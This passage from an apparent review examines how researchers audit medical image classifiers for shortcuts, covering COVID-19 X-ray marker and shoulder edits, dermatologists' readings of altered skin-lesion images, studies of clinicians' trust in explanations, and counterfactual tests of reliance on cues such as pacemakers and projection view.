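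To test the cues separately, the team edited radiographs by hand. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image. In two other negative images, they copied the shoulders and collarbones into the top corners, because shoulders tend to lie at the upper edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones.

As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. They then calculated

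p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random patches and r is the number that had a larger effect than the intended edit. A p-value of 0.005 therefore means that four random patches out of 1,000 had a larger effect. The last column of the table comes from working backwards from the published p-values in this way.

| Edit | Logit | Probability of COVID-19 | Odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
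|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 to −0.01 | 0.0001% to 49.8% | 1,000,000 times higher | 4 |
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 to 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% | 280 times lower | 0 |
| Negative image with shoulders moved up | −11.24 to −4.77 | 0.001% to 0.8% | 650 times higher | 4 |
| Another negative image with shoulders moved up | −8.75 to −3.33 | 0.02% to 3.5% | 230 times higher | 6 |

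The logits for the first shoulder edit differ by 6.47, but the figure's caption gives the change as 6.57. Rounding cannot explain the discrepancy, which is probably a typo and does not affect the conclusion.

None of the edits moved a prediction across 50%, so an auditor who counted only changed diagnoses would have recorded no effect in any of the four images. Yet one marker raised the odds a millionfold, and with a threshold of 12%, that edit would have produced a false positive. The positive image kept a probability of 98.8% without its marker, so the rest of the image was enough for the diagnosis. The classifier could have been using signs of lung disease, other shortcuts or both.

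A threshold of 50% is also very high for these classifiers. Only 0.3% of the images in Dataset I and 1.6% of those in Dataset II were positive, so a classifier with no information about an image should give it a logit of about −5.9 for Dataset I or −4.1 for Dataset II. Moving the shoulders raised the first image's score from almost certainly negative to roughly this baseline.

The random patches show that not every cut-and-paste edit of this size has the same effect. In the single-image shoulder tests, they also went into the same top corners, so disturbing the corners does not alone explain the result. The few random patches that did better than the new marker may have overlapped the old marker or covered some other cue.

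The control does not show whether the classifier responded to the marker's style or to any bright letter in that position. Swapping the markers had opposite effects on the two images, which suggests that style matters, since both images had a marker before and after the swap. Swapping markers between two positive images would test this directly.

DeGrave also reports tests on random samples from Dataset II. The team swapped markers in ten positive and ten negative images and moved the shoulders in 20 negative ones. In every image, the intended edit had a larger effect than the average random patch. This is good evidence that the single-image results were not flukes, but the shoulder control was weaker here. The random patches went to random positions, so part of the shoulder effect could come from making any change to the corners.

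Earlier audits had looked at far fewer images. The group that developed COVID-Net, one of the designs in the study, published heatmaps for three radiographs and found no shortcuts. Other groups whose data had the same flaw showed heatmaps for one to three.

Editing images can also answer questions that other methods leave open. Pedersen and colleagues attached simple read-outs to successive layers of MedCLIP to see where its confidence rose on PadChest images. Rises in the early layers were consistent with a response to scanner noise, but images from one of the two scanner manufacturers also had an "R" marker in the corner, so they could not tell which cue was responsible. Swapping the markers between images from the two scanners would separate the two cues.

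### Why some shortcuts survive external testing

A shortcut still raises the score at a new hospital if the classifier can recognise the cue there and the cue is linked to the disease in the same way. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether their networks could recognise projection view and sex by retraining them to predict each one. The retrained networks reached AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on both internal and external images. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) also reports AUCs of at least 0.90 for age, sex and body mass index from a single radiograph.

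The link to COVID-19 differed between cues.

| | NIH (negative) | GitHub-COVID (mostly positive) | PadChest (negative) | BIMCV (positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-back view | 40% | 26% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| Average age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the cue's frequency in positive and negative images. A classifier that learned from Dataset II to treat the front-to-back view as a sign of COVID-19 would get an AUC of about 0.77 on that dataset from the view alone. The same rule would get 0.43 on Dataset I, which is worse than guessing, because the front-to-back view is less common in that dataset's positive images than in its negative ones. The association between age and COVID-19 also reverses between the two datasets, so a classifier that relies on either shortcut would score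 lower in external testing.

Men are more common in the positive collection of both datasets, so sex still works as a shortcut in external testing. Predicting positive for every man gives an AUC of about 0.54 in each dataset, if everyone not recorded as a woman is counted as a man. Sex can therefore explain only a small part of an external AUC of 0.70 or 0.76.

Shoulder position may matter more. In both datasets, the average images show similar differences in patient position between the positive and negative collections, so a classifier that relies on these differences also benefits from the shortcut in an external test. Marker styles vary between repositories, so a classifier that learned them loses its advantage there.

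DeGrave and colleagues conclude from the lost performance and the shortcuts that survive that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. An AUC does not divide neatly into contributions from each cue, and a classifier can also do worse at a new hospital because real disease looks different there.

### What the remedies achieved

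DeGrave describes several attempts to reduce the detectors' reliance on shortcuts. Randomly flipping and rotating the training images changed the external AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for Dataset I and from 0.70 to 0.69 for Dataset II. Neither change was statistically significant.

Cropping every image to its central 75%, which removed the text at the edges, did not improve the external AUC either, even though the swaps had shown that the markers mattered. DeGrave's explanation is that the images contain many redundant shortcuts, so a network retrained without markers learns others, such as the size of the heart's shadow or the texture of the image. An experiment by Maguolo and Nanni (2020), which DeGrave cites, supports this, because their networks still performed well when given only the borders of the radiographs, without the lungs.

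Better data helped more. Dataset III takes its positives and negatives from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period, and has about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II. A classifier trained on it had an AUC of 0.79 on new images from the same source and 0.80 on Dataset I, where the classifier trained on Dataset II reached only 0.70. The researchers themselves judged that the heatmaps for 19 of 21 positive images focused more on the lungs, though some attention to shortcuts remained.

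The external score may be inflated, because the positives and negatives in Dataset I come from different sources, and any transferable shortcut the new classifier had learned would still raise its score there. But the average images in Dataset III show consistent markers, shoulders and borders, so the classifier is less likely to have learned such a shortcut. The most informative change may be the fall in the internal AUC from 0.995 to 0.79, which removed most of the false promise of the original result.

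### Later evidence

Later work mostly agrees with the audit. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), a separate study of 655 COVID-19 radiographs and 1,069 older radiographs of other pneumonia, cites the audit to support its observations.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested the same combination of sources with a different kind of model. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on the output of PubMedCLIP, which had already learned general features from medical images. The classifier got every NIH image right but wrongly classified 40% of the negative GitHub-COVID images as positive. The GitHub-COVID images are a useful test because they all share a source, so recognising the source cannot help a classifier tell positive images from negative ones. The team also found that PubMedCLIP treated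 pairs of positive images as similar because of text that appeared in both.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) looked for cues that cropping images or swapping markers could not remove. The team took 46,894 X-rays without findings, changed the contrast or sharpness of half, and trained networks to tell the two halves apart. Because the X-rays showed no disease, the networks could use only contrast or sharpness. The team then ran the networks on COVID-19 datasets and checked whether the networks' scores separated positive from negative images.

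On COVIDx, a public dataset that the COVID-Net project assembled, the sharpness detector had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On three other datasets, including a larger release of the BIMCV images used in Dataset III, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. These results show that the shortcut was available in COVIDx, but not that any particular classifier used it.

Zhang and colleagues then compared a COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx with one trained on images from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group. The positive and negative images from Henry Ford came from the same hospitals and period.

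| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The second row closely matches the result for Dataset III. An AUC near 0.8 may be close to the best these methods can achieve when the sources are well matched. If so, an AUC of 0.99 should have been a warning in itself.

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*. They retrained ten published designs on 20,515 radiographs from British hospitals. The AUCs were 0.65 to 0.78 at a Leeds hospital trust not included in the training data and 0.59 to 0.71 at a hospital in Granada, Spain.

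They also identified a problem that better-matched sources do not solve. When they left other kinds of pneumonia out of the Leeds test, the best design's AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. The classifier probably often confused other pneumonia with COVID-19, although this restricted test used only patients with a recorded pneumonia status, who may have differed in other ways. A heatmap or an edit could show such a classifier responding to diseased lungs, as it should, even when its diagnosis was wrong.

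It is unclear whether any of the flawed classifiers affected patients. According to the Allen School, at least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research, and DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent. Researchers have continued to publish COVID-19 classifiers without this kind of audit. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) describes one trained on public data and tested at a single outside hospital. The researchers acknowledge that they did not mask the markers, the borders or the area outside the lungs, so the classifier could still have used shortcuts present in both the training data and the hospital's images.

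## What physicians see in altered images, and whether it helps them

Anyone can see that a letter on a chest X-ray has moved, but recognising an abnormal pigment network in a mole takes a dermatologist. Researchers have shown altered images to physicians for two purposes. In an audit, physicians name the differences between altered images, which helps researchers identify what a classifier relies on. In patient care, a radiologist could use an altered image to judge whether a particular prediction is right. A method that works well for audits can still fail in patient care.

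### Two dermatologists and five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited how five classifiers tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps for the public. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier whose later version received approval for use in Europe. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition. The team used ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

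A modified form of progressive exaggeration produced two altered versions of each original image for each classifier, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other instead of with the original. Any flaw that the generator added to every image would appear in both versions, so they would not mistake it for a cue the classifier used.

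The team kept an original image only if, for all five classifiers, its pair fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold and neither of two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, could find distracting artefacts. This left 92 photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which gave 960 pairs at one per classifier for each image. The dermatologists examined the pairs separately and took about half an hour for every 20, or about 24 hours each for the whole set.

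The software shuffled the pairs from different classifiers and hid which image was benign. For each pair, the dermatologists first chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, then recorded every difference they noticed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped those descriptions into a list of terms, which the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs and could add to.

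The dermatologists noted darker pigment in the growth in most pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier. The classifiers usually treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which its training data did not include. The classifiers differed more in the other cues they used.

| Classifier | Some cues in the growth | Some cues outside it |
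|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Abnormal pigment network, patchiness, ulceration | Pinker images look more benign |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Raised shape, uneven border | Textured skin looks more benign |
| Scanoma | Abnormal pigment network, ulceration | Textured skin looks more benign; pinker images look more malignant |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Abnormal pigment network, white spots, visible pores | Darker surrounding skin looks more malignant |
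| SIIM-ISIC | Blue-white veil, white streaks, shininess | Darker surrounding skin looks more malignant; overall darkness and cooler colours also matter |

Some cues outside the growth may carry medical information. Brown spots can reflect sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair or skin grooves can suggest which part of the body is shown. But DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing that dermatologists commonly use these cues. Colour balance is harder to justify as a cue because it depends on the lighting and the camera.

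The team tested colour directly, without a generator, by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula and running all five classifiers again. DeepDerm gave pinker images more benign predictions and Scanoma gave them more malignant ones, as expected from the dermatologists' notes. This is good evidence for the colour finding. The team could not check the other cues this way, because no available technique could reliably add or remove, say, an abnormal pigment network without changing something else.

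The colour test also shows that how often a cue is noted is a poor measure of its importance. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, yet DeepDerm's score changed the most, falling by 0.17. Dermatologists can note a cue often because it is easy to see or because the generator draws it well.

In the ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently went with malignant predictions for all five classifiers, most strongly for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The dermatologists sometimes saw the darkening around the edge of the growth or in shadows, and sometimes across the whole background. The generators may have mixed skin tone with lighting, so it is unclear from the audit which one the classifiers used. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, since camera makers often tune colour and exposure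 for light skin.

Altered images also helped separate understandable errors from worrying ones. In one false alarm, Scanoma responded to dark pigment and an abnormal network in a harmless growth. The dermatologists on the team found the growth suspicious for the same reasons and would have taken a biopsy. In another, Scanoma responded partly to a lack of prominent grooves in the surrounding skin, which is a much weaker reason to suspect cancer.

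A classifier that agrees with dermatologists is not necessarily accurate. Of the five classifiers, Scanoma agreed most closely with dermatologists about which image looked more malignant, on both kinds of image, but others were better at detecting melanoma. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a separate set of photographs that included many patients with dark skin.

### A panel's explanations for chest X-ray features

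Lang and colleagues had a wider group interpret the images. Their panel for chest X-rays had one radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a specialist in human–computer interaction and a scientist who had worked across several medical fields. StylEx had already separated the features, so the panel saw one change at a time, in five animated examples that also showed how the prediction changed. The radiologist described the change first, the social scientists then commented, and everyone reviewed the notes before a joint discussion.

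The first classifier separated normal from abnormal X-rays with an AUC of 0.969. Two of the features the panel discussed were familiar signs of disease: an enlarged left side of the heart, and a widened central chest or prominent aorta. The third was exposure. The paper's abstract links abnormal predictions to underexposed images, but its results and tables link them to darker, overexposed ones. The panel suspected that the link came from portable X-rays, which vary more in exposure and often show sicker patients.

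The second classifier distinguished Black patients from all others, a task radiologists do not train for, with an AUC of 0.961. Its score for Black race rose when the bones stood out more, when the upper lungs were smaller, and when the collarbones sat lower relative to the top of the lungs.

The panel first expected higher collarbones to raise the classifier's score, because collarbones sit higher on portable, front-to-back images and Black patients in the United States go to hospital more often. The result was the opposite. In this dataset, 69% of the images of Black patients were front to back, compared with 75% of the others. This difference fits the direction of the result, but a rule based on the view alone would have an AUC of only about 0.53, so the view explains very little of the classifier's performance.

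More visible bones may indicate denser bones, but the panel would not conclude that the difference was biological, because race is a social category and the dataset had no information on nutrition or environment. Smaller upper lungs might reflect which patients doctors had screened for chronic lung disease. Lang and colleagues treat these explanations as hypotheses because StylEx shows only that a feature changes the prediction, not why the feature and the label are correlated in the data.

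An example from eye photographs shows the value of a mixed panel more clearly. A classifier for low haemoglobin responded to what the engineers called eye makeup. A medical expert pointed out that women wear more makeup and have lower haemoglobin on average, so the makeup was probably a proxy for sex. Other panel members noticed that only black eyeliner changed in the altered images, and asked whether the cue would work with other colours or darker skin.

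### Cues that experts overlook or explain too easily

Experts can report only what they notice and can put into words. DeGrave and colleagues let their dermatologists invent terms rather than limiting them to a fixed list, but acknowledge that human habits could still hide patterns peculiar to a classifier. In the study by Lang and colleagues, experts saw some changes that they could not clearly describe.

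Selecting which features to discuss makes this problem worse. StylEx's automatic filter passed 42 features across the eight classifiers, and the panels discussed 15 of them in detail, including three of eight for abnormal chest X-rays and three of nine for race. One expert in each field chose them, favouring changes that were clear, distinct from the others and physiologically plausible. That saves time when the aim is to learn about disease, but plausibility is a bad filter in a search for shortcuts, because a strange change near the edge of the image may be the most important one to discuss.

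The dermatology audit has a related weakness. It excluded an image if any of the five generators failed on it, and generators may fail most often on cues that are hard to draw.

Experts may also find a reason for almost any change. In one of the eye tasks, a classifier for poor blood-sugar control responded to a pale ring around the cornea. Before the medical experts knew the direction of the effect, they expected a thicker ring to raise the score, because the ring comes with age and diabetes control worsens with age. When it turned out to lower the score, the panel proposed that the sickest patients had left the screening programme, so the remaining older patients were healthier than average. Plots of the data supported this explanation, but the first one had sounded reasonable too. Asking experts to predict the direction before they see it is an easy way to expose such reasoning.

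*MiMICRI*, which describes a tool for altering heart scans, raises the same concern that people may rationalise an explanation without questioning it. The medical experts in its study could use the altered scans to reason about the classifier, but some scans were implausible. One expert objected, "that's not what a real person looks like". Physicians can also filter out unrealistic edits, as they did for Cooke and colleagues before the team tested classifiers.

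### Whether radiologists notice wrong predictions

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested the second use. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years' experience, judged 240 positive predictions from a DenseNet121, 40 for each of six findings. Half were false positives. The radiologists saw every prediction twice, once with three heatmaps and once with a Latent Shift video that gradually removed the features behind the prediction. A heatmap of the changes accompanied the video. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

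With the videos, the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01), and their confidence in wrong predictions rose by 0.04 (p = 0.57). To catch more errors, they would have needed to become less confident in the wrong predictions.

The gap between correct and wrong predictions widened by 0.11 points, but the study reports no test of this change. A significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in the other do not prove that the two rises differ. A rough calculation from the published spreads, treating the 240 ratings in each group as independent, gives a 95% interval for the widening of about −0.07 to 0.29, so the true improvement could be zero.

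The study gives separate figures for the two findings that improved most. The last row of the table follows from the overall averages, because each finding had the same number of images.

| Finding | Change for correct predictions | Change for wrong predictions | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 | 0.11 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Atelectasis | +0.23 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
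| Other four, on average | about +0.1 | about +0.1 | about 0 |

For the other four findings, the videos made the radiologists slightly more confident, both when the classifier was right and when it was wrong. A plausible reason for the result for masses is that the classifier sometimes mistook a port (a small device under the skin for giving drugs) for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the mistake obvious. But mass had the best result of the six findings, and with only 40 ratings in each group, chance could produce a gap of that size.

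An altered image is much more useful for exposing an error when the classifier relied on the wrong object than when it relied on the right area but gave the wrong diagnosis. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia because a lung looks hazy, but the haze is fluid from heart failure. The altered version would show a clear lung, just as it would for a patient with pneumonia. The radiologist would learn that the classifier responded to the haze, but not whether pneumonia or heart failure caused it.

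The scoring is also poorly suited to an audit. One radiologist thought the classifier was using the chest tube to predict pneumothorax. Anyone who noticed this should trust the classifier less, even when the patient has a pneumothorax. But the study treats 5 as the ideal rating for every correct prediction, so a low rating from a reader who spotted the shortcut would count against the method. The study also has no condition without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation is better than the prediction alone.

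### Laypeople and the classifier's answer

Mertes and colleagues ran a larger test of GANterfactual with 118 people they recruited online, only eight of whom had experience in health care. To explain a pneumonia classifier's output, they showed each person either altered images or one of two kinds of heatmap, LIME or LRP. LIME marks the regions that matter most in a simple approximation of the classifier, while LRP traces the score back through the network's layers. Participants could use a slider to blend the original X-ray into the explanation.

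Participants looked at 12 X-rays, three each of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. For each one, they gave their own diagnosis, guessed the classifier's, and then learned its answer. At the end they described what they thought the classifier looked for, and the researchers gave credit for mentioning the cloudiness of the lungs. The table shows the advantage of altered images in standard deviations.

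| Measure | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the classifier's answer | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it looked for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | Not significant |

An advantage of 1.47 is very large. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person with altered images would have beaten about 93% of those with LRP heatmaps. But participants could guess correctly without knowing much about the classifier, because the altered image always showed the opposite diagnosis. If the lungs became cloudier as the slider moved, the classifier must have called the original healthy, and a participant could learn this rule from the feedback. The better descriptions at the end are stronger evidence of understanding, although the advantage there was smaller.

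Participants also had to predict the classifier's answers, not judge whether they were right, so someone could predict every answer and still accept every false positive. Trust did not closely track understanding either, since the LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the group with altered images did, despite being much worse at predicting its answers.

Mertes and colleagues warn that their strong alterations, which suited laypeople, might look exaggerated to experts. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether clinicians find their images useful.

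### Convincing images of the retina and chest

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could recognise altered images. Six ophthalmologists (seven, according to the methods section) and four AI researchers saw three retinal photographs at a time, for up to 20 seconds, and picked the one they thought a computer had made. Guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

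The participants picked out 36.3% of the images from the diffusion model, with a 95% interval of 31.7% to 41.1%, so they did little or no better than guessing. Images from an older method that changes pixels directly were much easier to spot. Ophthalmologists found 90.4% of them and AI researchers found 80.6%. The diffusion model's images were less convincing for cross-sectional scans of the retina, where ophthalmologists beat chance for every diagnosis. They found 66.7% of the scans altered to look healthy, often because the model had filled in the damage without restoring the retina's normal thickness.

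In a second test, five ophthalmologists checked 20 real and 20 altered photographs for diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer. They graded 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the altered ones correctly, where the correct answer for an altered photograph was the diagnosis it was altered to show. The similar scores suggest that the alterations produced recognisable disease, but the test was small, and the reported interval for accuracy on altered photographs runs from about 64% to 88%. Ilanchezian and colleagues had also chosen altered photographs that most participants in the first test took for real.

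Images score higher on this second test when they match a physician's idea of the disease. A high score therefore supports using them to teach students or patients, but it is a poor measure of whether they would reveal a shortcut.

In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested altered X-rays as a teaching tool with 26 medical students and 16 doctors. The study had no classifier to explain. In one task, participants saw a real X-ray and two altered versions of the same patient, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge which version showed a named condition. Their average score was 67.0, where 50 would mean undecided. Scores improved by 6.8% from the first half to the second (p = 0.04), but the study had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from ordinary practice with the task.

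Across participants, confidence in this task was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (r = 0.03). In another task, they had to tell a real X-ray from an altered one. When the real image showed pleural effusion and the altered one pneumonia, the more confident participants tended to be less accurate (r = −0.50). The participants were mostly students, so these figures may not apply to radiologists, but they are a reason for caution about studies that measure only readers' confidence.

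### Trust in wrong predictions

A convincing explanation can raise trust in a prediction without giving a reader more reason to believe it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and did not evaluate its content. Realistic altered images could add to this effect. The expert who found a heart scan implausible had a reason to doubt the tool, but the ophthalmologists who could not pick out the altered photographs would not have that reason.

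Physicians often accept wrong predictions even before they see an explanation. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining the source of the uncertainty brought their confidence closer to the truth in two of three types of cases. An altered image usually shows only what would reverse the prediction, not why the model is uncertain.

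In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations published up to November 2025. Only five used altered images of this kind. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the studies, and the reviewers rated about 60% of all the studies as having a high risk of bias. Their total of 861 clinicians includes the 118 people in Mertes and colleagues' study, nearly all of whom were laypeople.

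Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Diagnostic results improved in 23 of 34 studies, but some of that improvement may have come from the model's prediction alone. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

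Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even on images that the researchers had chosen because the model got them wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy.

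In both studies that found a benefit, the explanations were designed to make clinicians question the model, for example by presenting the case for competing diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues list one of these among the five studies that used altered images. An altered image may therefore protect patients better when it comes with an argument against the classifier's prediction than when a radiologist sees it as support for that prediction.

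## Measuring dependence on one suspected cue, and retraining to remove it

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular shortcut, such as a chest drain, can test this by changing that cue in an image, leaving the disease alone, and measuring how far the prediction moves. A classifier that relies only on the disease should give the same score before and after the edit. Most of the methods described so far search for whatever change would flip a diagnosis, but here the auditor chooses the change, and the diagnosis may stay the same.

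### From a suspicion to a number

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect test images with and without the cue, from patients with and without the disease.
2. Edit each image to add or remove the cue, and check that the disease still looks the same.
3. Make a control edit that disturbs the image about as much but leaves the cue alone.
4. Run the classifier on the original and both edited versions, and compare the scores.

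The simplest measure is the mean shift, the average change in score from the original image to the edited one. Another is the share of predictions that flip. This share is easier to explain to hospital staff, but it doesn't count large shifts that do not cross the threshold.

The mean shift can be zero even when an edit changes every score, for example if it raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2. Averaging the absolute shifts avoids this, but the average then also includes shifts caused by unrelated disturbances, such as a slight blur from the editing tool.

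The control edit shows how much of the shift comes from such disturbances. The COVID-19 audit used random patches as the control for its marker swaps. When a generator makes the edit, the closest equivalent is to have it redraw the image without changing the cue.

### Pacemakers, chest drains and rulers

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, built a diffusion-based editor for this kind of test. They first train a separate classifier to recognise the cue, for example a pacemaker. As in MedDiME, a classifier's gradient guides the denoising, but here the gradient comes from the cue classifier and pushes the image towards "pacemaker" or "no pacemaker". Halfway through, the editor starts marking the areas where its estimate of the finished image differs most from the original, and it restores the original everywhere else.

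The editing process does not use the classifier under audit, so it cannot add adversarial noise tailored to that classifier. The method is also fast enough for large tests. It edited 1,000 face photographs in 46 minutes, while DiME, the method it builds on, took 12 hours because it generates a complete new image at every step.

To check that the test works, Weng and colleagues planted shortcuts of known strength. For each cue they built three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the disease also had the cue. In the 50% set, the cue did not help predict the disease. They trained a classifier on each set, then added or removed the cue in a balanced set of test images.

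| Disease and cue | Diseased training patients with the cue | AUC, same mix as in training | AUC, balanced images | Mean shift, cue removed | Mean shift, cue added | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
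| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.01 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | −0.01 | +0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

The average size of the shift grew with the strength of the planted link for all three cues, as it should if the test measures dependence. The AUC also fell on balanced images, but a drop in AUC doesn't show which cue caused it. As Weng and colleagues point out, if patients with pacemakers also tended to have text markers on their images, either could explain the drop. The test also needs no diagnostic labels, so an auditor can run it on new images that nobody has read.

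The last column gives the average size of the shift, regardless of direction. It was 0.12 even for the classifier that had no reason to use pacemakers, although that classifier's mean shifts were close to zero. Editing alone may therefore account for about a third of the 0.36 for the most biased classifier. Without a control classifier for comparison, an auditor could easily mistake a result of 0.12 for a mild shortcut.

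Adding a drain raised the most biased classifier's score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, probably because the editor often failed to remove the drain. The cue classifier's confidence moved by an average of 0.22 after a drain edit, compared with 0.76 after a pacemaker edit. RadCF, the generator with explicit controls, has a similar problem. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* reports that when RadCF added or removed support devices in a Brazilian collection, separate networks detected the requested result in only 73% of images. A small shift after a removal is therefore weak evidence that a classifier does not rely on the cue, unless someone has checked that the cue is gone.

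The editor may also change signs of the disease when it changes the cue, because the two go together in the images it learned from. Weng and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by training their pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease, so that it could not treat the disease as a sign of a pacemaker.

### Switching the projection view

Projection view affects the whole chest, so confining the edit to a small area does not work. The RadCF team tested this harder case by planting a link between view and pleural effusion in ten training sets from the NIH collection. The planned share of effusion patients with a back-to-front image rose in steps of 0.05, from 0.50 in the set with the weakest link to 0.95 in the set with the strongest. The planted link ran against the pattern in hospitals, where the sickest patients usually have front-to-back images.

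The team trained DenseNet121 classifiers on each set, used RadCF to switch the view in every test image, and counted how many effusion predictions crossed 50%. The table's AUC for view alone was calculated from the published image counts.

| | Weakest link (0.50) | Strongest link (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion among front-to-back training images | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| Effusion among back-to-front training images | 17.9% | 81.0% |
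| AUC from view alone | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Predictions changed by switching the view | 11% | 47% |

The share of changed predictions rose almost steadily across the ten levels (rank correlation 0.94). As a control, the team flipped the original images left to right, shifted them slightly and varied their brightness and colour. The effect of these alterations stayed about the same as the link grew stronger, so the classifiers had not simply become more sensitive to any change.

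This control leaves out the generator, and RadCF's view edits often appeared to change the effusion status too, so some of the changed predictions may have been correct. But all ten sets of classifiers were tested on edits from the same generator, and a constant flaw in those edits would not easily explain a rise from 11% to 47%. The 11% could come from editing errors, from the small link that remained even in the weakest set, or from both.

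An auditor examining a hospital's classifier gets only one such figure, and a result of 20% would be hard to interpret on its own. The auditor could train a series of control classifiers with planted links of known strength and see where the hospital's classifier falls among them.

The RadCF team also concludes that ordinary accuracy measures would miss the shortcut the edits exposed, because the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Their own figures make this doubtful. If the test images had carried the strongest planted link, view alone would have given an AUC of 0.96, and a classifier that relied on view should have scored nearly as high. Instead, the AUC declined as the link grew stronger. The test images probably had a much weaker link than the training images, in which case the decline was a sign of the shortcut.

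### Adding one disease and checking the scores for others

A classifier can also use one disease as a cue for another. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod to test this by adding a single condition to a radiograph without findings. RoentMod combines two existing models and needs no further training. RoentGen generates chest X-rays from text and was trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. A general image editor lets RoentGen start from a real radiograph instead of pure noise.

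A prompt such as "right pleural effusion" guides the edit. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise the editor adds to the radiograph, and so how much the result can differ from the original. The team tried 100 combinations of settings on five images and asked a radiologist to pick the best. They settled on a strength of 0.4. An edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

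A radiologist with eight years' experience and a resident with four then rated 400 edited images each. The 800 images came from 100 radiographs, each edited once for each of eight conditions. Neither reader knew which condition the prompt had requested.

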